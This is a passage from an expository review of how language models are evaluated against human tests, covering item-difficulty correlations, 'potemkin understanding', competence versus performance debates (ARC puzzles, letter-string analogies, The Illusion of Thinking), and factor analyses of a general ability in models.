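| USMLE | Best model, three probability measures | .29 to .33 |
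| PANCE | Best model, best measure | .39 |
| Competition mathematics | Error rate across 35 models | .34 |

Säuberli and colleagues found the highest correlations on the Cambridge reading items. On American school tests in reading, history and economics, the correlations were mostly weaker and varied widely between grades. They were negative on some history items for nine- and ten-year-olds, so the models were more confident of the right answer when the item was harder for children. With so many comparisons, a few such results could be due to chance. Model size had no clear effect on these correlations, although larger models came closer to the students in how they spread their probabilities over the four answer options. *HUME* (2025) compares whole tasks rather than single items, and reports a correlation of .52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language.

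Even a correlation of .56 means that human difficulty accounts for less than a third of the variation in a model's results. Some of the disagreement is probably an artefact of the methods used. The probability that one model gives to an answer is a rough substitute for the success rate of a population of models. The mathematics ratings reflect how hard a problem should be for people, not how many people solved it. And if models get nearly all the easy items right, their results on those items vary too little to correlate well with human difficulty, a problem that *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes for simulated students. The correlations are therefore evidence against strong invariance, but they don't show exactly how badly it fails.

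An examiner who sees a student solve a hard problem usually assumes that the student can also solve easy ones, but that assumption is much less safe with a model.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this worry in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that an exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake when defining, writing or judging one, so a single well-chosen question can reveal the misunderstanding.

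Let X be the set of all statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation f gives each of them a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't, and f\* is the correct interpretation. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F<sub>l</sub> the set that language models can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set S of questions with the following property:

if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

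A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must therefore have understood the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation of the concept, f, differs from the correct one, f\*. The term comes from villages that were only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>). This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because a particular keystone also works if every way models misunderstand the concept leads to a mistake on at least one of its questions. Teachers know how students tend to go wrong from years of marking their work, but nobody has comparable knowledge of models.

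The problem arises when someone infers from a model's exam score that the model can use the concept elsewhere. It doesn't affect predictions about other questions from the same source as the exam.

For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts by judging whether something was an example of one, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't qualify. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

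For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The 0.55 means that the models misjudged about 28 percent of the examples. The researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean chance performance, since a coin toss would get half of these yes-or-no questions right.

The researchers also tested whether the models had a wrong but consistent idea of each concept. They asked nine models to produce an example or a counterexample and then, in a separate query, to say which it was. On average the models contradicted themselves in 11 percent of cases (the paper doubles this rate and reports 0.22). GPT-4o did so in 32 percent and o3-mini in fewer than 2 percent. In another test, the models wrote and answered questions related to ones they had already got right, then marked their answers. The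 marks conflicted with the models' own answers 31 percent of the time, although this figure doesn't separate mistakes in answering from mistakes in marking.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post also criticises the lack of a human comparison group. Both objections are serious because Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no person would show this pattern of right and wrong answers. They defend the claim with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried larger keystones, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but its later answers improved only modestly.

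The larger keystones partly address the complaint that a definition is too easy. But without human results, nobody knows whether people who can define a slant rhyme would misjudge 5 percent or 25 percent of the same examples. The post is also right that doubling makes the first rate hard to interpret. It also halves the other two rates, though the paper describes doubling only for tasks with a 50 percent chance of success.

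The experiment is good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but weaker evidence that this gap is unique to machines. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about current models from their rates. But the formal argument doesn't depend on those rates. Anyone who takes passing a human exam as proof that a model understands something still needs a reason to think that a model that misunderstood it would fail.

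### What counts as a respondent

Loadings, item difficulties and keystones describe a population, and it is unclear what counts as a population of AI systems. Researchers have built populations from separate models, repeated runs of one model, different prompts, and *personas*, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Säuberli and colleagues treated the same probabilities both as the answers of a group of students and as those of a single average student.

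Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, and different prompts show how much its score depends on wording. Personas show how a model portrays people, which it may do poorly. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares the answers of 200 personas with a scale calibrated on people. On 12 of 14 items, the personas' answers were more predictable than human answers. When the model answered repeatedly as the same persona, its answers varied only about a third as much as the human scale implied. The 200 personas are therefore a poor substitute for 200 people. They also can't be counted as 200 AI systems, because a single model produced all of them.

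Human factor loadings come from differences between people, so the natural way to check whether a test measures the same ability in models is to treat each model as a respondent. But models are not independent. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few pretrained ones. One family can strongly influence the result. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to .61, where 1 means identical and .95 or more counts as equivalent.

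Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on law raises its average score, but, as Sühr and colleagues point out, it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence has risen too. Invariance can fail between languages as well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 21.0 percent of the MMLU items it examined functioned differently in Spanish than in English, and 69.1 percent in Swahili. A model's English and Swahili scores therefore aren't on the same scale.

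The population of models also changes with every release, so a test that worked the same way in the models of 2024 may not in those of 2026. Researchers can reduce some of the differences between models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same practice before each benchmark, in effect trying to make the intercepts more equal. This can make models more comparable with one another, but it helps less with comparisons to people, because nobody can give a person as much practice as a model gets.

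## Success without the ability and failure despite it

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they do with it. Tired people make grammatical mistakes that they would notice in someone else's speech, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what they know. In 2020 Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Some critics object that a machine doesn't "know" anything, so *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids the word. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

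A student can pass an exam by cheating, or fail it because of nerves despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models worry almost exclusively about success without competence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call performance at best "defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn it.

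### Clever Hans

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and naming the composers of pieces of music. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, either to give a number or to choose from a list. Observers suspected the trainer of a hoax, but the horse also performed when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry judged its abilities genuine.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that the horse was watching for small changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines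 (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of a 2025 lecture.

Sending the trainer away had not removed the cue, because anyone who knew the answer gave it. Pfungst's controls worked because they tested the horse when it could see nobody who knew the answer. A control can test only an explanation that somebody has thought of, and thinking of it can take years. In 2007 psychologists reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced happily at the top, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the other puppet. The lead researcher on the 2007 study replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal hard to see. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell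 regrets that such exchanges are rare in AI research.

### Contamination and shortcuts

If a language model's training data contain the test items, the model may repeat a memorized answer. To reduce this risk, researchers can write new items, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K, keep a set of items secret, or search the training data for the test items. But a search misses paraphrases, and most developers don't publish their training data. A new item may also resemble old ones so closely that the model can adapt a solution from its training data.

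Researchers change the rules of a familiar task to make remembered solutions less useful. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested models on several altered tasks, including addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. In base 9, 35 + 28 is 64 instead of 63, because 5 + 8 makes one nine and four units. GPT-4 and three other models of the time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. People also find base 9 harder, so a drop in score doesn't prove the lack of a general method. A model's drop is stronger evidence when people who do both versions drop less.

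A shortcut is a way of getting items right without the ability being tested, and it can work even on items that nobody has seen before. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected a shortcut in a set of 18 problems about stories. The solver reads a story and chooses which of two others has the same causal structure. The correct story often also resembled the first one sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent, and people's fell from 78 to 70. People may therefore have used the resemblance too, and 18 stories are too few to show that GPT-4 depended on it more.

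Swapping the order of the answers gave a clearer result. GPT-4 solved all 18 problems when the right story came first but only 13 when it came second, while people scored 78 percent either way. A tester can also remove the information the ability needs, as Pfungst did. If a model still picks the right story without having read the original, it must be using something other than that ability.

### The ARC puzzles

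The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence and allow fair comparisons between people and machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge that he considers close to innate in people, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private.

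A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85 percent on 100 private puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54 percent. Soon after, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on a different set with little computation and 88 percent with much more. People had averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet's team released a harder version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

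A high score doesn't show that a model solved the puzzles the way Chollet intended. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev et al., 2023) had already introduced simpler puzzles in groups, each built around one concept, such as "inside and outside". People scored far higher than the programs tested at the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) also reported a large gap between people and GPT-4.

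*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gave ConceptARC's 480 test grids to three reasoning models and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with a digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest numbers in the grid and took the second smallest of them. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

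| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% |

The figure for people leaves out the 18.8 percent of their correct grids that came with no rule or an unclear one. If those count as failures, people stated the intended rule 74.0 percent of the time, about as often as o3. That is probably too harsh, since someone who didn't write down a rule may still have understood it. People also worked from colours and the models from digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would find the same odd rules. The results do show that o3 found the intended rule less often than its accuracy, which was slightly above people's, would suggest.

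When the puzzles were presented as images instead of digits, accuracy understated o3's ability. o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent. It often understood the puzzle but then misread or miscopied the grid.

Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and ? to test whether models depend on the digits. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77–81 percent to 63–67 percent on the public ARC puzzles, and from about 23 percent to 13–17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles made the model depend on the usual digits. But the symbols might also be harder for a model to read, and GPT-5.2 kept most of its original ARC score. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, so these figures don't show how well the best models do now.

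Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles, partly because the ConceptARC puzzles had been public since 2023. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each, and tested models whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63.48 percent of the grids, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. If Qwen had either understood a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or failed on every grid, it would have solved about 63 percent of the puzzles in full. If its chance of success had been the same on every grid and independent of the other grids, it would have solved 0.6348<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 percent. The actual share lies between these two figures. Models may find rules that work on only some grids, or find the right rule and make mistakes when writing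 out a large grid. Beger and colleagues noticed that models had particular trouble with puzzles that require copying most of a complex grid.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Sceptics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper. On the strongest version of this view, a model's output reflects only which symbols tend to appear near one another. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* using rules for invented languages, where the most likely string of letters is usually wrong. They described the rules to the models but gave no examples of correct output.

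One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. A model that has just read a list of such pairs might repeat them whatever its instructions say, so the researchers needed a control. They gave the models three kinds of prompt, 50 times each. The first asked for an ordinary story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but included the list of rare pairs. The third presented the pairs as word parts of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In the typical GPT-4o story, the rare pairs made up 0 percent of all letter pairs with the first prompt, 0.2 percent with the second and 57 percent with the third, so the instruction to use the list had a far larger effect than reading it. Llama, a model without post-training, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts that contained the list.

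In a harder task, the models had to translate into a code that shared no characters with the prompt, and some of their answers were exactly right. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

These results refute the strongest form of the parrot idea, since one clear case of a model following a new rule is enough. They don't show how reliably models follow new rules, and Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models understand language as people do. They also grant that everything the models did was pattern matching if "pattern" can mean something as abstract as a grammatical rule. Under that definition, the disagreement is about how abstract the patterns are.

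### Failing for the wrong reason

Early experiments suggested that dogs can't keep track of an object they can't see. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs were bad at finding the reward. But *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) reports that the container distracts dogs, and they follow it rather than the reward. Later studies with several other methods suggest that dogs do know where hidden objects are.

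Voudouris and colleagues compare this with language models that make mistakes when adding large numbers. A model receives a number as tokens, each of which may cover several digits. If the software splits numbers into groups of three from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 becomes 890 and 12. A person would line the numbers up from the right, but here the last token holds the units of the first number and the tens and units of the second. Writing the numbers as 1,234,567 and 89,012 could make the groups match. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better when researchers reduce this problem. Failure on the original format still matters to a company that wants to use the model on invoices without commas.

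The way a tester asks a question can also create an auxiliary demand. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One shows the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asks which is the better sentence. The other checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the second method gave different and often better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from using grammar, just as many fluent speakers can't explain why a sentence is wrong. Someone who wants a model to mark essays, however, needs to test whether it can answer questions about grammar.

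Unequal preparation can distort a comparison between people and models. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen, so the original comparison had partly measured who understood the task.

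Researchers disagree about how to avoid this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some want identical tests for people and models, while others want to adapt each test to the way its subject works. Lampinen's examples partly combined the two approaches by giving the models some preparation, as the people had received, but in a form that suits a language model.

### Anthropocentric bias

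Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. Besides task demands, they discuss two other causes of misleading failures. One is that a model may not have had enough computation. In one experiment, a model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing its top answer was "jars", but after more rounds it was "glow sticks". The other cause is that one part of a network can interfere with another. Small networks trained on a type of addition developed a general method while they still had memorised answers, and their scores on new sums stayed lower until the memorised answers had faded.

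They also criticize *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model has no real competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. A model with a general method of addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a model that looks up sums in an enormous table can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

This complicates the ConceptARC results. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini changed a coloured cell if it touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues counted this as an unintended rule because it replaces the idea of containment with connections between cells. Yet it is close to how a mathematician would define the outside of a closed shape, and it should work for many shapes. Claude's rule about the second smallest number fails if the colour codes change. Both rules count as unintended, but only Claude's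 is good evidence that the model missed something general. Beger and colleagues also care whether models use the intended rules because people need to understand a model's explanations to work with it.

People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text, so one could reply that human thinking is the only standard available. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point when looking for abilities in models, but not as a requirement for machines. They expect researchers to revise their list of abilities as they learn how models work.

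A defender of AI could abuse this account by blaming every failure on some auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf accept such an explanation only if the demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They think the best way to check the first condition is to look inside the model.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy, including many letter-string problems like this one. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

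Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in its training data. They scrambled the alphabet and also used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of problem. Lewis and Mitchell raised a similar objection in early 2024 and published fuller results that November. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent across many altered alphabets, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3, 45 percent for GPT-4 and 35 percent for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On harder problems, people and models both did badly.

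Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the scrambled alphabet adds an auxiliary demand. They argued that solvers must convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and language models are known to count badly. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code, it did about as well as people. It used the code to look up positions and worked out the rule itself, usually with an accurate explanation. An entirely new alphabet made no difference. On one type of problem with two-letter steps, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step.

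Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. In the scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n, the string b f z t becomes b f z n because n comes after t, and solving this doesn't require knowing that t is the ninth letter. GPT-4's code, which numbered the letters from 0, turned the problem into 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, a familiar kind of number pattern. Letter-string problems were invented to study analogy without arithmetic, so they argued that the code bypassed what was being tested. They had also asked the models which letter comes next or before in an altered alphabet, and GPT-4 was right in at least 97 percent of cases without code.

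That last result is hard to reconcile with the counting explanation, at least for steps of one letter. Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that counting doesn't explain. In another of the 2023 tests, the solver fills the empty cell in a grid of digits, which was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's rose from 72 to 77. In a separate check, GPT-4 had no trouble locating the empty cell. When the empty cell is at the end, a model can just continue the text, as it was trained to do.

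Millière and Rathkopf nevertheless find Webb's explanation plausible. People also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but they can glance back at the printed alphabet, so this takes them less effort.

Newer models have produced different results. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave five of them 1,200 problems from Webb and colleagues' test (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, 2026).

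| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb and colleagues' study, people scored 51.5 percent on problems with steps of two letters, so only GLM-5.3 scores lower than people. The failure that started the dispute has therefore disappeared in strong models, and GPT-5.4 was no longer even OpenAI's newest model by then. Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, but reasoning models can write out the positions of letters without it. All the problems use a single alphabet from a public test, so some models may have trained on them.

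The weaker models' scores may be too low. Qwen repaired only 3 percent of faulty sequences correctly when the steps were two letters long. Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-4 got all ten problems of this kind wrong, but its answers all followed an alternative rule that also fitted the example. Long and colleagues would have marked such answers wrong because they counted only exact matches with the expected answer.

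None of this settles whether GPT-3 could reason by analogy in 2023. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions. Lewis and Mitchell showed that its success without such help depended on familiar conditions. The two groups can accept each other's data because they disagree about which part of the task counts as analogy.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models have a hard limit. They gave models puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't write out long chains of steps, such as DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary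 models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, appeared the same month. It objects that the models may have run out of room to write their answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. It concludes that the tests failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing".

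The Tower of Hanoi shows how much length can matter. With N discs, the shortest solution has 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves. Suppose a model knows the method but makes a slip in one move out of a thousand. If the slips are independent, its chance of writing a perfect list is

0.999<sup>2<sup>N</sup> − 1</sup>

Suppose a model understands how to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but has an independent 0.1 percent chance of error on each move. Its chance of finishing without an error is 97 percent for 5 discs (31 moves), 36 percent for 10 discs (1,023 moves) and under 2 percent for 12 discs (4,095 moves). Its score falls sharply as discs are added, even though it understands the method equally well at every size.

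The calculation shows only that slips could produce such a curve. Someone could also argue that carrying out a long plan without mistakes is part of reasoning, and for some jobs it is. The objection about unsolvable puzzles, however, doesn't depend on how reasoning is defined. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle isn't a mistake, so those items should be removed.

A better test would give the model many positions from the middle of a 12-disc puzzle and ask for one good move each time. If it nearly always chose well, the length of the answer would be the likely cause of the collapse. Asking for a program that solves the puzzle also avoids a long list of moves, but textbooks contain such programs, so the model might recite one. The Apple study used models from 2025 or earlier, so its results don't show whether or where the accuracy of current models collapses.

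### When help supplies the ability

GPT-4 did better on the scrambled-alphabet problems when it could use code, and Lampinen's models did better on nested sentences when they were given a few examples. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, also did well with help, but the help was his questioners' unintentional cues to the answer. Researchers need a way to tell whether help has removed an obstacle or replaced the ability that the test was supposed to measure.

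Help can supply the ability a test is meant to measure even if it doesn't contain the answers. A calculator contains no answers to an arithmetic test, but it does all the arithmetic. Giving people and machines the same help was a good remedy in Lampinen's case, but giving everyone a calculator would still ruin an arithmetic test. Checking whether the subject can manage later without the help doesn't show whether the help supplied the ability, either. People who need glasses to read a history exam will fail again without them, however much history they know.

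Millière and Rathkopf's condition, that the obstacle be independent of the ability, covers these cases. Eyesight is independent of knowing history, and arithmetic is independent of planning how to solve a word problem. Cobbe and colleagues could therefore reasonably give their early models a calculator if they wanted to measure planning. But the condition only works if people agree on what the ability is. Webb and colleagues treat looking up a letter's position as separate from analogy, while Lewis and Mitchell think the task is meant to test seeing the relation between letters directly, without numbers. An experiment can't decide between these definitions, though each side can say which one it is using.

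An example of a nested sentence can help a model in two ways. It can show what kind of answer the experimenter wants, and it can show that a verb may belong to a distant noun. Researchers can separate these effects by also trying examples with short, simple sentences. If those help just as much, the benefit probably comes from clarifying the task. If only nested examples help, the model may be learning the grammar from them.

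Researchers can also offer the same help where the suspected obstacle is absent, as Beger and colleagues did with ConceptARC. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, permission to run code raised its accuracy from 5.6 to 29.2 percent, and it often used the code to read the picture. When it received the puzzles as grids of digits, the same permission barely changed its accuracy, which went from 77.1 to 75.6 percent. This suggests that code made up for poor vision rather than supplying the abstract rules. The comparison would have been less informative if accuracy on digits had already been near 100 percent without code, because code could not have raised it much.

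Checking what the help did is also useful, because it may work for an unexpected reason. For example, Gemini earned more in the inspection game after making bad predictions.

The company with the invoices has an easier decision. If its software will always provide a calculator and convert scans to text, it should test the model with both, even if they change what "reasoning" means. But a tester who writes "one of these totals is wrong" above each faulty invoice gives the model information that nobody in the office will have in advance.

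## Whether correlated scores reveal a general ability

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. A model that is good at mathematics, for example, is usually good at history questions too. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people for more than a century, and many explain it by a general ability that affects performance on every test. If models have such an ability, a single number could describe how capable a model is, and a high GSM8K score would be some evidence of how well a model would handle the company's invoices. But other causes can also produce this pattern.

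### Factor analysis with four tests

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Four of the tests are enough to show how factor analysis works: two history tests with long passages to read, a test of statistics, algebra and econometrics, and GSM8K.

| | GSM8K | Mathematics | European history | US history |
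|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | .80 | .68 | .67 |
| Mathematics | .80 | 1 | .80 | .78 |
| European history | .68 | .80 | 1 | .97 |
| US history | .67 | .78 | .97 | 1 |

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few latent variables, or factors, that could produce such a table. If two tests share only one factor, and all variables have a variance of 1, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. Suppose the four tests, in the order of the table, have loadings of .82, .97, .82 and .81 on a single factor. GSM8K and mathematics should then correlate at .82 × .97 ≈ .80, as they do. These loadings reproduce five of the six correlations to within .01. The exception is the correlation between the two history tests, which is .97 rather than the predicted .66. These two tests must share something else, perhaps the reading of long passages, so a second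 factor must affect only them.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor. The four squared loadings average about .74, so researchers would say that the factor explains 74 percent of the variance.

However, two correlated abilities with no general factor fit the same table just as well. Suppose a mathematical ability has loadings of .82 and .97, a historical ability has loadings of .99 and .98, and the two abilities correlate at .83. These values also reproduce all six correlations to within .01, so the researcher has to choose between the two descriptions on other grounds.

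The researcher must also decide how many factors to keep. One common method, *parallel analysis*, compares the real data with shuffled data in which any correlation is accidental. The researcher keeps a factor only if it explains more of the variation in scores than the corresponding factor in the shuffled data.

### The general factor in people

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. He proposed a single latent variable, *g* for general intelligence, to explain these correlations. According to Ilić and Gignac, human test scores correlate at about .45 to .50 on average, and the general factor explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores.

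Some of the rest is systematic, because some tests correlate more strongly with one another than *g* implies, as the two history tests did. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which summarises decades of factor analyses of human scores, allows for this by arranging abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top. Below it are about 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, and reading and writing. The bottom layer contains narrow skills, such as long division.

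*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single thing in the mind that would cause it. The pattern is very well established. Researchers have found it in many populations, general factors from different test batteries correlate above .95, and *g* predicts success at school and at work. Researchers still disagree about what causes the pattern.

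In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern doesn't require a single cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = .5, close to the average found in people. A factor analysis of many such tests would produce a strong general factor, even though this mind has no general ability. In another theory, abilities help one another grow during childhood, for instance when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books.

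### One factor, three factors or eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply factor analysis to language models. Later papers with more models or more tests include *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026). These papers report different numbers of factors.

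| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | one general, one narrower | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eight | threshold of 85% together |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one | 75% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight factors were uncorrelated, so whatever all the tests had in common had to be divided among them. They also used a simple threshold that, as Krakauer notes, tends to keep too many factors. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis and kept one factor, on which all ten of their benchmarks had loadings above .76.

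Burnell and colleagues named their three factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Their factor model fit the data poorly, scoring .70 on a common index where psychologists want at least .90. They had expected a poor fit with so few language models. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks.

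The reasoning factor may reflect whatever OpenAI did to two of its models, such as training them to follow instructions, as much as it reflects reasoning. These two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the factor, and none of the other 27 models scored above 1.04, so the factor mostly separates those two from the rest. A test of recognising toxic comments had a loading of .83 on the factor, while questions from the American law school admission test, which do require reasoning, had a loading of only .46.

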